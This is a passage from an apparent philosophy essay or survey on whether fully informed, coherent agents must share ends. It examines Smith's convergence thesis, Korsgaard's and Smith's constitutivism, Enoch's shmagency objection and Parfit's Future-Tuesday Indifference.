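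In an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that descriptions do not always tell people what a life is like, so they would have to learn some of it by living it. But having lived one life may make it impossible to experience another as it really is. His example is the life of an Amish woman who does not know what other options society has for her. Someone who had already lived as a jazz musician and a city lawyer could move to an Amish farm, but she would not find out what life there is like for a woman who does not know those alternatives.

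She might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted this would help. She would remember loving the farm when she knew nothing else, and despising such places when she was a lawyer. She would still have to decide which of these reactions to trust, and recovering the memories of so many lives at once might upset her too much to decide well.

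Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms the following year. Rosati stressed that what people notice and feel in a life depends on their character. One might have to be reckless to know what a reckless person's life is like for her, and cautious to know what a cautious person's life is like for her, but nobody can be both at once. It is also unclear why a person should take advice from a later self who had acquired whatever traits she needed to appreciate every life.

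These objections are most serious for theories that compare whole lives. Ruth and Victor disagree about something simpler, and to understand it they mainly need to know what agony is like. But a claim about what all fully informed agents would want requires that such agents be possible. If they aren't, the claim would have to be about agents who know a great deal, and a critic could always ask whether the next fact would change their minds.

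### Could an agent who knew everything deliberate?

Another difficulty concerns an agent's knowledge of her own future. Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that nobody can know what he will decide before he decides it, because deciding is making up one's mind about what to do. If Ruth already knows that she will give the stranger the painkiller, she has nothing left to decide. Philosophers of religion have raised the same puzzle about whether an omniscient God could make up his mind. Theories of ideal agents often require an agent both to know every relevant fact and to deliberate correctly. If those facts include her future choices, she seems unable to do both.

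The problem also arises when an ideal agent advises someone else. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) asks whether a fully informed adviser who knows what you will do could still want you to do it. On a common view, a belief tends to disappear when a person perceives that the world does not match it, whereas a desire tends to remain and move her to change the world. Strandberg suggests that once the adviser knows the world will match her desire, the desire may disappear. You might keep your own desire because you know you will act only if you have it, but your action does not depend on the adviser's desire.

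It isn't clear that desires disappear in this way. A mother who is certain that her son will recover still wants him to recover. Even if desires do disappear, a theorist can define full information so that it excludes an agent's own future choices. To choose well, Ruth needs to know what would happen if she gave the stranger the vial or withheld it, but not which she will do. She would also learn nothing about whether relief is worth wanting from knowing which she will do. So the argument rules out literally omniscient agents, but not agents who know everything relevant to their choices.

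### Smith's convergence claim

The theories so far allow informed agents to have different ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that talk of reasons presupposes that such agents would share the same ends. He wanted to explain how moral judgements could be about objective facts without assuming facts that science could not recognise. To do this, he defined what is desirable as what people would want if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism.

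Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates what this immunity required. A person must not be ignorant or mistaken about how to achieve her ends. The strength of her desire for a means must match how much she wants the end and how likely she thinks the means is to work. If vividly imagining something for its own sake pleases her, she must also be disposed to bring it about. Her ultimate ends must be suitably general and form a set that is as coherent and unified as possible. Sobel reports that Smith also excluded depression and other conditions that distort what people want.

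Victor can meet all these requirements. A critic might say that his end is not general enough, because he wants other people to suffer but not himself. But Victor could fix this by coming to want his own suffering too, which would make his ends more unified but no kinder.

Smith saw that agents could satisfy all this and still want very different things. He thought that a person's wants would then be arbitrary, because they would depend on the desires she happened to start with, and that nothing arbitrary could justify an action. So he added the condition that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were otherwise immune to criticism would come to want it.

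Smith used "everyone" to mean every possible agent. He says that even if all actual people wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, and would still want this after ideal reflection, their agreement would be arbitrary, because they might have wanted something else. So his claim is much stronger than a prediction about human beings. A single possible Victor who met the other requirements but still wanted people to suffer would refute the claim that all such agents come to care about others' well-being.

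### What would the agents agree on?

Sobel points out that agents could converge in ways that would make no difference to Victor. They might all agree on a theory of reasons on which Ruth has reason to relieve suffering and Victor has reason to cause it. Or they might all want something very general, such as to live a good life. Smith's argument requires them to share more specific desires.

He treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so he did not need them all to prefer beer to wine. Someone who prefers beer can agree that if she preferred wine, a bar with good wine would be the place to go. But if agents treated all their desires this way, they would converge only on satisfying whatever desires they had. Ruth would then have to want herself to cause suffering if she had Victor's desires, but she wants herself not to cause it even in that case.

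She treats kindness as what Gibbard calls an ideal, something to live by whatever one happens to want. Sobel concludes that Smith's agents would have to agree about which desires are matters of taste and which are ideals, and share all their ideals. This requirement goes well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they were to stop caring about clothes, though they don't think others are irrational or immoral for dressing badly. Full rationality would have to remove such personal ideals as well.

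Agents can also share an end in one sense and still want incompatible things, as when two people each want the larger slice of cake. Smith counted this as convergence, because both would express the desire in the same words, "I want the larger slice". Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that Smith did not see how much trouble such desires would cause him. Smith had allowed that a father may have a reason to save his own child instead of two strangers, simply because the child is his. Howard imagines two parents whose children are both drowning, with only one life preserver between them. If what each parent has reason to do is what is desirable, and "desirable" means the same for everyone, then saving the first child seems both more and less desirable than saving the second.

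Howard's solution is that aims, and not only outcomes, can be valuable. The aim that a parent would express as "save my child" is valuable, full stop, but nobody else can have it, because nobody else can think of the child as "mine" in the same way. Each parent can then pursue a valuable aim, even though their aims conflict. Howard says his colleagues tend to find this odd, because it makes the value of rescuing a child depend on how the rescuer thinks of her.

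Even if he is right, convergence would not rule out conflict. Two ideal parents might fight over the life preserver without either being able to criticise what the other wanted. Ruth and Victor's conflict is different, because they would still disagree about suffering if neither had a special tie to the victims.

Strandberg argues that even if ideal agents agreed, ordinary people might not have the same reasons. He borrows Smith's example of a man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash. If the man were fully rational, he would shake his opponent's hand. But he actually wants so badly to hit his opponent in the face with his racket that he had better leave the court. Smith concluded that people's reasons depend on what their ideal selves would advise them to do, not on what those selves would do. But then a calmer loser should get different advice, even if both men's ideal selves want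 exactly the same things, so what each man has reason to do still depends on the desires he happens to have.

Smith can count those desires among each person's circumstances, as he did with tastes. Strandberg finds this strained, and thinks it gives up any substantial sense in which reasons are independent of desires. His objection threatens Smith's claim that moral requirements are the same for everybody, but it would matter less to a critic of ultimate ends. If Victor's ideal self cared about other people, he might advise Victor to keep away from them and Ruth to visit them. Both pieces of advice would still rest on the view that nobody should want people to suffer.

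### Do reasons need convergence?

Several critics argued that people can have reasons and moral commitments without expecting convergence. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who criticised Smith's theory in 1996, had earlier devised a thought experiment that raises the problem. On a planet they call Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their lives, much as we do. But they feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly than we do, so they judge acts by fixed duties, whereas we (let us suppose) judge them by their consequences.

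Suppose that further reflection would not bring the people of the two planets any closer to agreement. On Smith's theory, there would then be no moral reasons on either planet, however firmly the people on each agreed among themselves. He could avoid this by requiring convergence only within each planet. But then "right" would mean something different on each planet, and an argument between the two peoples would be a misunderstanding. Their argument, like Ruth and Victor's, looks like a real disagreement about what to do.

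Lenman objects more directly in *Michael Smith and the daleks* (1999). He argues that people can justify their moral commitments from within the outlook they already have, and that finding no further justification need not undermine those commitments. Nor do they have to expect every rational agent to agree. Smith replied in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that Lenman's criticisms missed their target and that the view behind them was implausible.

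Sobel examines Smith's two arguments for the requirement. The first is that if reasons were relative to each person's desires, two people arguing about reasons would be talking about different things. Sobel replies that they can both talk about one particular person's reasons. If Ruth and a friend ask what Victor has reason to do, they are discussing the same thing, and on a desire-based theory they can be wrong about his reasons by misjudging what he would want after good deliberation.

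The second argument is that arbitrary desires cannot justify anything. Sobel answers that a preference for chocolate ice cream gives a person a reason to choose chocolate, even though he could rationally have lacked that preference. Sobel also sees no confusion in thinking that his optional projects give reasons to him and not to others. He adds that if an agent deliberated exactly as Smith recommends and then found that other rational agents had reached different desires, she would, on Smith's view, have no reasons at all. Ruth could then lose her reason to relieve suffering merely because Victor could exist.

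Smith now accepts part of this. He says he was wrong to demand convergence on non-moral reasons, because people need to be free to decide how to live based on whatever they happen to want. He still thinks moral reasons must apply to everyone, whatever their desires.

### Why Smith gave up his argument

Even if moral reasons require convergence, someone has to show that it would happen. Facts about how to achieve ends will not produce it, and neither will generality or coherence, because agents can meet those standards while wanting different things. In 1994 Smith relied instead on moral argument. Someone who comes to believe that a thing is desirable but does not want it has incoherent attitudes, so if argument changes her beliefs about what is desirable, coherence should lead her to change her desires too. Smith expected that as people became better at critical thinking and religion lost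 influence, they would drop views without good arguments behind them, and that perfect reasoners would end up with the same beliefs and ultimate ends.

He now thinks that this reasoning fails, and credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who identified the problem in 2010. Philosophers argue about morality by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until they all fit, a state they call reflective equilibrium. But if the beliefs they start from are bad, their conclusions will be bad too, however well they fit together.

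Smith illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners. Each studies the other's premises carefully and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could justify to one another. Each wants what his theory tells him is desirable.

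To defend convergence, Smith would have to show that at least one of the agents who disagree is not an ideal reasoner, presumably because that agent started from a bad premise. The natural test of a good premise is whether it leads to knowledge of what is desirable. But Smith's use of this test would be circular, because on his theory whether anything is desirable depends on whether ideal reasoners converge.

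In 1994 he tried to avoid the circle by excluding people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never explained how to recognise these faults without first assuming which ends ideal reasoners would share. Ruth would face the same problem if she accused Victor of arrogance for keeping his view after hearing all her arguments, because she has kept her own view too.

Some philosophers appeal to history, saying that people's moral views have been growing closer. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that this could have happened for reasons that do not involve objective moral facts, so agreement alone would not be evidence that such facts exist. Historical evidence would not establish Smith's original claim anyway, because the claim concerned all possible agents and the evidence covers only human beings.

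Because Smith's argument fails, Ruth can't infer from Victor's wanting people to suffer that he must have overlooked a fact or contradicted himself. But the failure doesn't show that ideal agents would have different ends. Smith says that if the arguments in *The Moral Problem* were all we had, it would be no surprise that some philosophers conclude that nothing is morally desirable. He doesn't conclude this himself, because he now thinks he can derive a more limited convergence from what it is to be an agent.

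## Does being an agent commit one to particular ends?

Smith's new argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that anyone who acts is thereby committed to some principle or end, much as anyone who plays chess is committed to its rules. If a chess player moves her rook diagonally, her opponent can correct her without having any view on whether chess is worth playing. Similarly, if Victor's wish for other people to suffer violates the principle or end that he is committed to as an agent, Ruth can make a shared-standard criticism of him, even though he has his facts right and his preferences satisfy the axioms.

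### The means-end norm

The least controversial candidate is the norm that people should take the means to their ends. Philosophers state it in two ways.

- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe some act is necessary for it, you intend the act.
- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe some act is necessary for it, rationality requires you to intend the act.

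The difference matters for the madman who intends to start a nuclear war and believes that pressing the button is the only way to do it. The narrow-scope version requires him to intend to press it, while the wide-scope version also lets him comply by giving up his intention to start the war. Victor complies with both, since he takes the means to his end. Constitutivists are interested in the norm because it seems to apply to people whatever they want.

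This is awkward for a Humean who thinks that every reason depends on a desire, since the means-end norm should then depend on one too. James Dreier, who defended the moderate Humean against Broome, argued in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997) that the norm can't depend on a desire. He borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades the tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to keep adding premises without end. Most readers conclude that a rule of inference is not another premise, since a thinker must be able to move from premises to conclusions before she can use any premise.

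Suppose a woman wants to catch a train and knows that she must leave the house at once, but feels no inclination to leave. We might give her a second desire, to take the means to her ends. Leaving would then be a means to satisfying that desire too. But she isn't moved to take the means to what she desires, so neither this desire nor any further one will make her leave. No desire can supply the means-end norm, because a desire can lead a person to act only if she already follows that norm. So even a Humean seems to need one requirement that holds whatever people want.

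A Humean who accepts one such requirement can no longer object that requirements of this kind are too mysterious to exist. But Dreier's regress supports only the means-end norm. Someone who follows that norm but cares nothing for other people would act kindly if he were given a desire for their welfare. Kindness can therefore depend on a desire in a way that following the means-end norm cannot, and anyone who thinks kindness doesn't depend on a desire needs a separate argument.

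Christine Korsgaard offered the beginnings of an argument that being an agent commits one to particular ends in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She pointed out that people can follow a norm only if they could also break it. Suppose a man says that he is going to see a dentist before his toothache gets worse, but stays in bed every morning. If his end is just whatever he wants most when he acts, then his end each morning is to stay in bed, and he takes the means to it. On this account, nobody could break the norm of taking the means to one's ends. To say that the man has failed, we have to distinguish what he feels like doing from what he has committed himself to doing, and explain why the commitment still binds him when he feels like doing something else. Korsgaard concluded that there can be no requirement to take the means to an end unless something gives the end itself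 some authority.

A Humean can accept the distinction but reject the conclusion. As with Talia's missing tally, the man's intention and his conduct don't fit together, and this is a fault whether or not the intention had any authority. Even if an end needs authority, the agent might give it that authority himself. Korsgaard considered a person who binds himself to an end just by willing it, without thinking it good, which she treated as a sort of existentialist heroism. If that is enough, Victor can meet her condition. To exclude him, she needed to show that an agent's authority over his own ends obliges him to respect other people's.

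### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Korsgaard tried to show in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that being an agent does commit one to particular ends. She starts from the fact that people, unlike dogs, can notice their desires and ask whether wanting something is a reason to act. In her view, calling a desire a reason means saying that it has passed this scrutiny.

To decide whether it passes, a person needs a principle. If something outside her imposed the principle, her choice would not be free, so she can know in advance only that it must be something she could treat as a law. Korsgaard takes this to be the content of Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could will as laws. A maxim combines an act with a purpose, and she uses an example from Plato to show that the two must be judged together. A man may keep his own weapon because he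 wants it. He may also refuse to return a friend's weapon because the friend has gone mad and might hurt someone. But he may not refuse to return it because he wants it for himself, even though the act and the purpose were each acceptable in one of the other maxims.

Korsgaard does not claim that this requirement alone leads to morality. She says a person could take as her law to act on whatever she desires at the moment, or to promote her own interests. Victor also has a law, which is to cause suffering wherever he can.

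The law a person adopts depends on what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. A woman may think of herself as a mother, a Catholic or a psychiatrist, and each identity gives her reasons to do some things and rules out others. If she values being a psychiatrist, she needs no further argument against gossiping about her patients.

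People can give up most of these identities, but Korsgaard argues that a person cannot give up all of them, because she would then have no reasons and could not act. She needs some identity because she is a reflective being, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value the humanity that makes her need them. Korsgaard also presents the argument as a regress, which starts with anything a person takes to be good and repeatedly asks what makes it good. In a passage quoted in Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, she says that the regress ends with "rational nature, or the power of rational choice", which must then be valuable unconditionally.

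So far the argument concerns only how a person regards herself. Korsgaard admits that consistency doesn't take it any further, because someone can grant that your humanity makes your ends reasons for you while denying that it makes them reasons for him. She therefore attacks the idea that reasons are private. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could not be a language that only one person could understand, since nothing would count as using its words wrongly. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, can't be private, and that people share them whenever they talk to each other. If a student asks to see her teacher now and the teacher offers three o'clock tomorrow instead, each of them treats the other's needs as bearing on what the two of them should do.

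She applies this to a man who is tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard thinks he will realise that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think that his tormentor had an obligation to stop. If he also sees himself as one person among others, he has to admit that he is under the same obligation now. He can't escape by refusing to listen, because he knows the stranger's language and so can't hear her words as mere noise, and hearing them as words already involves recognising that she is someone.

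### Where the coherent Caligula can refuse

Some critics think the argument fails before it gets to other people, because something can be a condition of value without being valuable. Painkillers would be worthless if nobody were ever in pain, but it doesn't follow that we should value pain. Perhaps a person's ends would not be worth pursuing if she had no power to choose them, but we would need a further argument to show that the power itself has unconditional value. *Korsgaard on the foundations of moral obligation* (2003) concedes that we must value our own humanity in some sense, but objects that this sense is too weak to support a robust account of moral obligation. Victor certainly values his power to choose in some sense, because he could not cause much suffering without it.

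The coherent Caligula comes from Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*, a response to Korsgaard's lectures. If someone could live by a complete and consistent plan whose sole aim was other people's suffering, then consistency in living does not require morality. Such a person can grant that he must value his own humanity and still refuse to conclude that he must value everyone else's.

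Gibbard's planning theory helps explain why this refusal is consistent. Victor's plan covers every situation, including being the person he torments. For that case, he can plan to hate the pain and do all he can to escape, and also plan not to resent his tormentor. Since Gibbard ties judgements of wrongness to resentment and guilt, Victor does not think that a tormentor does wrong, whoever the victim is. When the stranger asks how he would like it, he can truthfully reply that he would hate it, and carry on without claiming any privilege for himself. Korsgaard says that the stranger's appeal never really fails. This may be nearly true of human beings, since almost everyone resents being tormented, but consistency does not require that resentment.

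Korsgaard's comparison with language doesn't help her. On her own reading, Wittgenstein's argument permits a personal language as long as someone else could learn it. The parallel conclusion is that other people must be able to understand a person's reasons, and Ruth understands Victor's very well without counting them in favour of anything. A chess player likewise understands her opponent's reason to protect his queen, and may use that knowledge to take it. A Kantian might reply that the two players share the aim of having a good game. That seems right about chess, but Victor and his victims share no aim of that kind.

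The best Kantian answer, I think, starts from Victor's attitude to his own end. He thinks suffering is worth pursuing, and doesn't regard his cruelty as just a quirk. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, a later restatement, Korsgaard argues that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. If Victor's choosing an end is enough to make it worth pursuing, that must be because he is able to choose, not because he is Victor in particular. His victims are also able to choose, and they have chosen not to be in pain, so he ought to count their ends as worth pursuing too.

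This would be a powerful reply to an egoist who thinks that his ends matter because they are his. Victor does not have to think that, because he counts the agony itself in favour of an act. He can deny that his choosing it adds anything, just as Ruth would deny that the relief of pain matters only because she chose it. He can even agree that reasons are public, and say that everyone has a reason to cause suffering. Korsgaard would object that things are worth wanting only because somebody wants or chooses them. But this view is contested, and Victor can reject it without contradicting himself.

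### Hare's attempt to close the gap

R. M. Hare had tried a shorter argument from one person's preferences to everyone's. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, describes how Hare's view developed. Hare thought that moral judgements are prescriptions, which a person must be willing to apply to every case with the same general features, whichever position she would occupy in it. In his early work, he allowed that some people might vividly imagine being each person affected and still want something terrible to happen in all such cases. He called these people fanatics but did not think they were inconsistent.

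By 1981 Hare thought he could show that they were ignorant or inconsistent. He relied on the principle that if I know I would prefer something with a certain strength in someone's position, I must now prefer, with the same strength, that it happen if I am in that position. Suppose Victor's preference for torturing a man has a strength of 3, the man's preference against it has a strength of 10, and Victor knows this. By Hare's principle, Victor must also have a preference of strength 10 against being tortured in the man's place. If he has to choose one prescription for both positions, the stronger preference outweighs the weaker and he must give up the torture.

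Smith says that few philosophers believed Hare and that the principle is plainly not a conceptual truth. Jay, in Gibbard's example of Ida's big funeral, violates it without being incoherent. Hare could have called the principle a requirement of rationality instead, but then he would have had to give up his Humean view that ultimate desires are neither rational nor irrational. The principle also would not exclude every Caligula. If Victor's preference had a strength of 12, Hare's method would favour the torture, unless other people's preferences changed the result.

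### Smith's argument from ideal agents

Smith accepts something close to Kant's conclusion, although he admits that he does not understand Kant's argument well enough to evaluate it. His own argument, developed most fully in his papers of 2024 and 2025, begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off a host at the host's expense, so a parasite that does this more successfully is a better parasite, and we can call it better in this sense without praising it.

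Smith thinks agents are also a kind of this sort. An agent acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them, so sharks are agents, and perhaps some insects are too. We can therefore rank agents by how well they can find out what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it. An ideal agent has these capacities to the greatest possible degree. She could learn whatever can be known, no matter what the world was like, and satisfy any desires she happened to have, provided they can be satisfied.

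Smith adds that an ideal agent must have and use these capacities robustly. A sailor who gets home because the wind happens to drop would have drowned in some slightly different situations, whereas a better sailor would have got home in most of those too. Similarly, Smith says that an ideal agent would still do well in a range of possible worlds slightly different from her own, including ones in which she is slightly less than ideal.

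Even a Humean has to allow for this, as Smith shows with the example of self-control. He compares two agents who are otherwise ideal, but only one of whom has self-control. Neither is tempted to act against her better judgement, but either might have been. If the one with self-control had been tempted, she would still have done what she had most reason to do. Her self-control could be as simple as a reflex that makes her pinch herself whenever she is about to be irrational, so that the pain brings her to her senses.

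An agent's capacities can also fail because of what she did earlier. Suppose a man of thirty does not care what happens to him at fifty. He might ruin his mind with drink, or arrange to deceive his later self. If he merely happens not to want to do these things, his later success depends on luck. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must want, just because she is ideal, to have the capacities of an agent in future and not to interfere with her own use of them.

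Smith then applies the same reasoning to other people. Most of us learned to think and act because others helped us, and we can go on doing so only because others do not deceive or disable us. If they merely happened to want to help, our capacities would again be fragile. Smith therefore holds that ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have the capacities of an agent and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He calls these the desires to help and not to interfere.

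If the argument works, the Humean view contradicts itself, because it implies both that an ideal agent can have any ultimate ends and that she must have the ends that make her capacities robust. People's reasons depend on what their ideal counterparts would want them to do, so everyone, including Victor, has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere. Smith counts these as moral reasons, and people also have non-moral reasons to do whatever else they want. He used to claim that ideal agents would share all their ends, but now claims only that they would share two.

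On Smith's view, we have reason to help a wider group of beings than on Kant's. The group includes infants and many animals, because they too have desires and try to satisfy them. We also have reason not to interfere with what others do, except when their actions interfere with someone else, so Ruth may stop Victor from torturing someone.

Smith does not say exactly how much each reason weighs. He suggests that the best option comes closest to the balance people would strike between helping, not interfering and living as they like if everyone were ideal, and he accepts that this is vague. Davis's *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* examines a theory with the same two requirements and argues that not interfering matters more than helping. Smith allows that either reason can outweigh the other. Where philosophical argument can't settle the weights, he thinks people may have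 to agree on social rules.

### Where a critic can resist Smith

Smith's move from other people's desires to one's own is open to doubt. Victor's capacities may well be safer if the people around him want to help him and not to interfere with him. That explains why he needs other people to have those desires, but not why he needs to have them himself. It would seem to be enough for him to live among people like Ruth.

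Smith can answer that Ruth's capacities are not robust if she lives next to Victor, so she is not ideal. Since an ideal agent must live among ideal agents, Victor is not ideal either. This answer has some force where Victor depends on the people he hurts, because disabling them makes his own position less secure. But he could spare his doctors and guards and torture people he will never need. The argument is weaker still for animals. Smith's conclusion protects fish if they are agents, but Ruth's ability to pursue her ends does not depend on how Victor treats them.

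A critic could also dispute whether having ideal neighbours is the best protection. Smith considers an agent who is powerful enough to dominate everybody else, and one who is causally isolated from them. He replies that both are vulnerable, because in nearby worlds the first is less powerful and the second is not isolated. But ideal neighbours might also have been different. Suppose that, out of ten nearby worlds, a tyrant's defences fail in one and Ruth's neighbours interfere with her in two. The tyrant is then the more robust agent. Smith would say that Ruth's neighbours have the self-control to leave her alone even if they lost the desire to. But they would exercise it only if they still believed that they had most reason not to interfere, and the tyrant may have equally good backup defences. Which agent is safer depends on which worlds count as nearby, and the concept of an agent doesn't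 seem to settle that.

In 2024 Smith put the argument as a comparison between theories. Other things being equal, he says, one theory of reasons is better than another if its ideal agents would more robustly do what they have most reason to do. His theory does better than the Humean one by this test. But it is unclear why the test should be a guide to what reasons there are. If people had reason to do only very easy things, ideal agents would very robustly do what they had reason to do. Smith also requires a good theory to explain as much as its rivals, which would exclude this absurd theory. Still, a Humean can accept that Smith's ideal agents are more robust in this way without agreeing that this gives anybody a reason to be like them. Smith leaves for another occasion the argument that his account is better than every alternative, not just the Humean one.

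Finally, the argument does not show that Victor's end, wanting others to suffer, is in itself a mistake. Smith imagines a scale of pains that runs from agony so extreme that it can leave a person unable to act to a feeling so faint that it has no effect on what the person does. Causing agony is clearly interference, but causing the faintest pain is not, although it is still a pain, and there is no sharp boundary between the two. An agent could therefore have both of Smith's desires and still want other people to be in slight pain for its own sake. On Smith's theory, he would even have a non-moral reason to bring it about. So the argument, if it succeeds, shows only that Victor lacks two ends he ought to have and that he ought not to torture people.

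### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard or Smith is right about what it takes to be an agent. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he does not mind failing to be one. He is content to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything that agents do but lacks the aim that is supposed to be essential to agency. If a constitutivist insists that what he does is not really action, he can answer that he never cared whether people called it action, and ask why he should perform actions instead.

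The objection relies on the fact that a standard can apply to someone without giving him a reason to meet it. A clumsy burglar is bad at burglary, but this gives him no reason to practise. A chess player has a reason to obey the rules only if she has some reason to play. So a constitutivist seems to need to show that there is a reason to be an agent, and the nature of agency cannot supply one.

The usual reply is that people cannot opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Luca Ferrero developed this reply in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). A chess player can stop and ask whether to go on playing, using standards that have nothing to do with chess. But someone who asks whether to go on being an agent is deliberating about what to do, and so is already exercising agency. He can end his agency, for example by killing himself, but in deciding to do so he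 still acts as an agent. Smith's starting point suggests a similar reply. He argues that anyone who reflects on what she can know will discover that she exists and is an agent, since attending to a question is something she does.

Enoch thinks this shows only that we are stuck with agency. A prisoner forced to play chess may still have no reason to try to win. Defenders of the reply can point out that the prisoner has a life outside chess from which to judge the game, whereas nobody has a standpoint outside agency. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch answered that his question does not require such a standpoint. People who cannot leave a country can still ask whether its laws deserve their obedience, and an agent can likewise ask whether the aims that make him an agent are worth having.

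Whoever is right, constitutivists face a difficulty in using this reply against Victor. Plausibly, nobody can escape being an agent in the thin sense of having ends and generally taking the means to them. But Victor is already an agent of that kind, and a very good one. Korsgaard and Smith need a richer conception, on which agents value everyone's humanity or ideal agents want to help. Victor deliberates and acts without meeting either condition, so it is hard to see how deliberating could commit him to meeting one.

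Smith can say that the standard applies to Victor even though he falls short of it, because a bad agent is still an agent, just as a bad parasite is still a parasite. But then Enoch's question returns, since Victor may not care where he comes in the ranking. Smith would reply that having a reason to do something just is having an ideal counterpart who wants one to do it, so Victor has a reason to help whether he cares or not. His not caring doesn't refute this, any more than a madman's indifference to evidence would show that he has no reason to believe what the evidence supports. But Smith would then be making a reasons-based criticism, and Victor would have to accept Smith's theory of reasons before he could see it as a criticism. Enoch, who believes that there are irreducibly normative facts, thinks that no account of agency can replace them. In his view, if Victor ought to care about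 other people's suffering, it is because there is a reason to care about it that does not come from what it is to be an agent.

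## Is a coherent agent with a terrible end making a mistake about reasons?

A philosopher who agrees with Enoch that some reasons don't come from agency can look for an example of someone who is coherent and well informed but plainly wants the wrong thing. Derek Parfit invented the best-known example, a man who doesn't mind the prospect of agony if it will come on a Tuesday.

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

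In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares a great deal about what his future experiences will be like. He cares equally about all of them, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning ahead, he would choose a very painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he is the person it will hurt. He also knows that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar, and he has no other belief that might justify his choice.

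The axioms of decision theory allow this. Suppose the Tuesday operation would cause 10 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 1 unit. On Monday the man gives the Tuesday operation a utility of 0 and the Wednesday operation −1, so he prefers Tuesday. If he ranks all his options by expected utility on this scale, he satisfies all four axioms. Parfit still thinks he is clearly irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains and its coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. If Parfit is right, an informed and coherent preference can still be irrational.

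Parfit thinks Hume missed this because he took reasoning to be about beliefs alone, when there are also reasons for acting. People's reasons for acting are seldom their own desires. Someone who helps a stranger usually does so because the stranger needs help, and someone may read a book because it is witty. In each case the reason is a feature of the thing wanted. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He therefore suggests that a desire is irrational if its object has no feature worth wanting, and more irrational if its object is worth avoiding.

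Parfit sees nothing irrational in merely unusual tastes, such as loving cold showers, or hating the squeak of chalk while tolerating similar squeaks. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who would like there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. His clearest cases of irrationality involve arbitrary lines. One man cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but nothing to those a quarter of a mile farther away.

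Someone who thinks rationality is only coherence might accuse the Tuesday man of being inconsistent over time. Suppose his operation is due on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he minds the pain, so he pays another £10 to move it back. He has spent £20 to end up where he started, like the woman who kept trading hot drinks. But on Monday he could avoid this loss by signing a contract he cannot cancel. He would then go through agony to escape a slight pain, so the fault Parfit had in mind would remain.

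### Street's reply

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) answers Parfit by arguing that readers should imagine the man's psychology in detail before they trust their reaction to him. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she fills in the story.

On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules the agony, and on Tuesday he regrets it and tries to escape, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. This makes it hard to tell what is wrong with the Monday choice. Readers may be reacting to his inflicting agony on an unwilling victim, which looks more like cruelty than a mistake about his own good.

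On the other reading, the man's indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some strange evolutionary history made him this way. He feels pain on Tuesdays but stays calm about it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Since he doesn't suffer as other people would, his choice of Tuesday no longer seems obviously irrational.

Chappell replies that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. Suppose Indy loses track of the days in a dungeon. One morning he notices that pain has stopped bothering him and concludes that it must be Tuesday. His indifference doesn't depend on any thought about the date, so he may just prefer to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is a sensible preference and isn't really about Tuesdays.

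Chappell therefore imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day, but who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would feel as bad to him as on any other day. To test for this indifference, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience. In the Tuesday session, the machine makes the person believe that it is Wednesday and suffer intensely. In the Wednesday session, he suffers only moderately. A man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays must choose the Tuesday session. If Indy chooses it too, he no longer seems reasonable, and if he refuses, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

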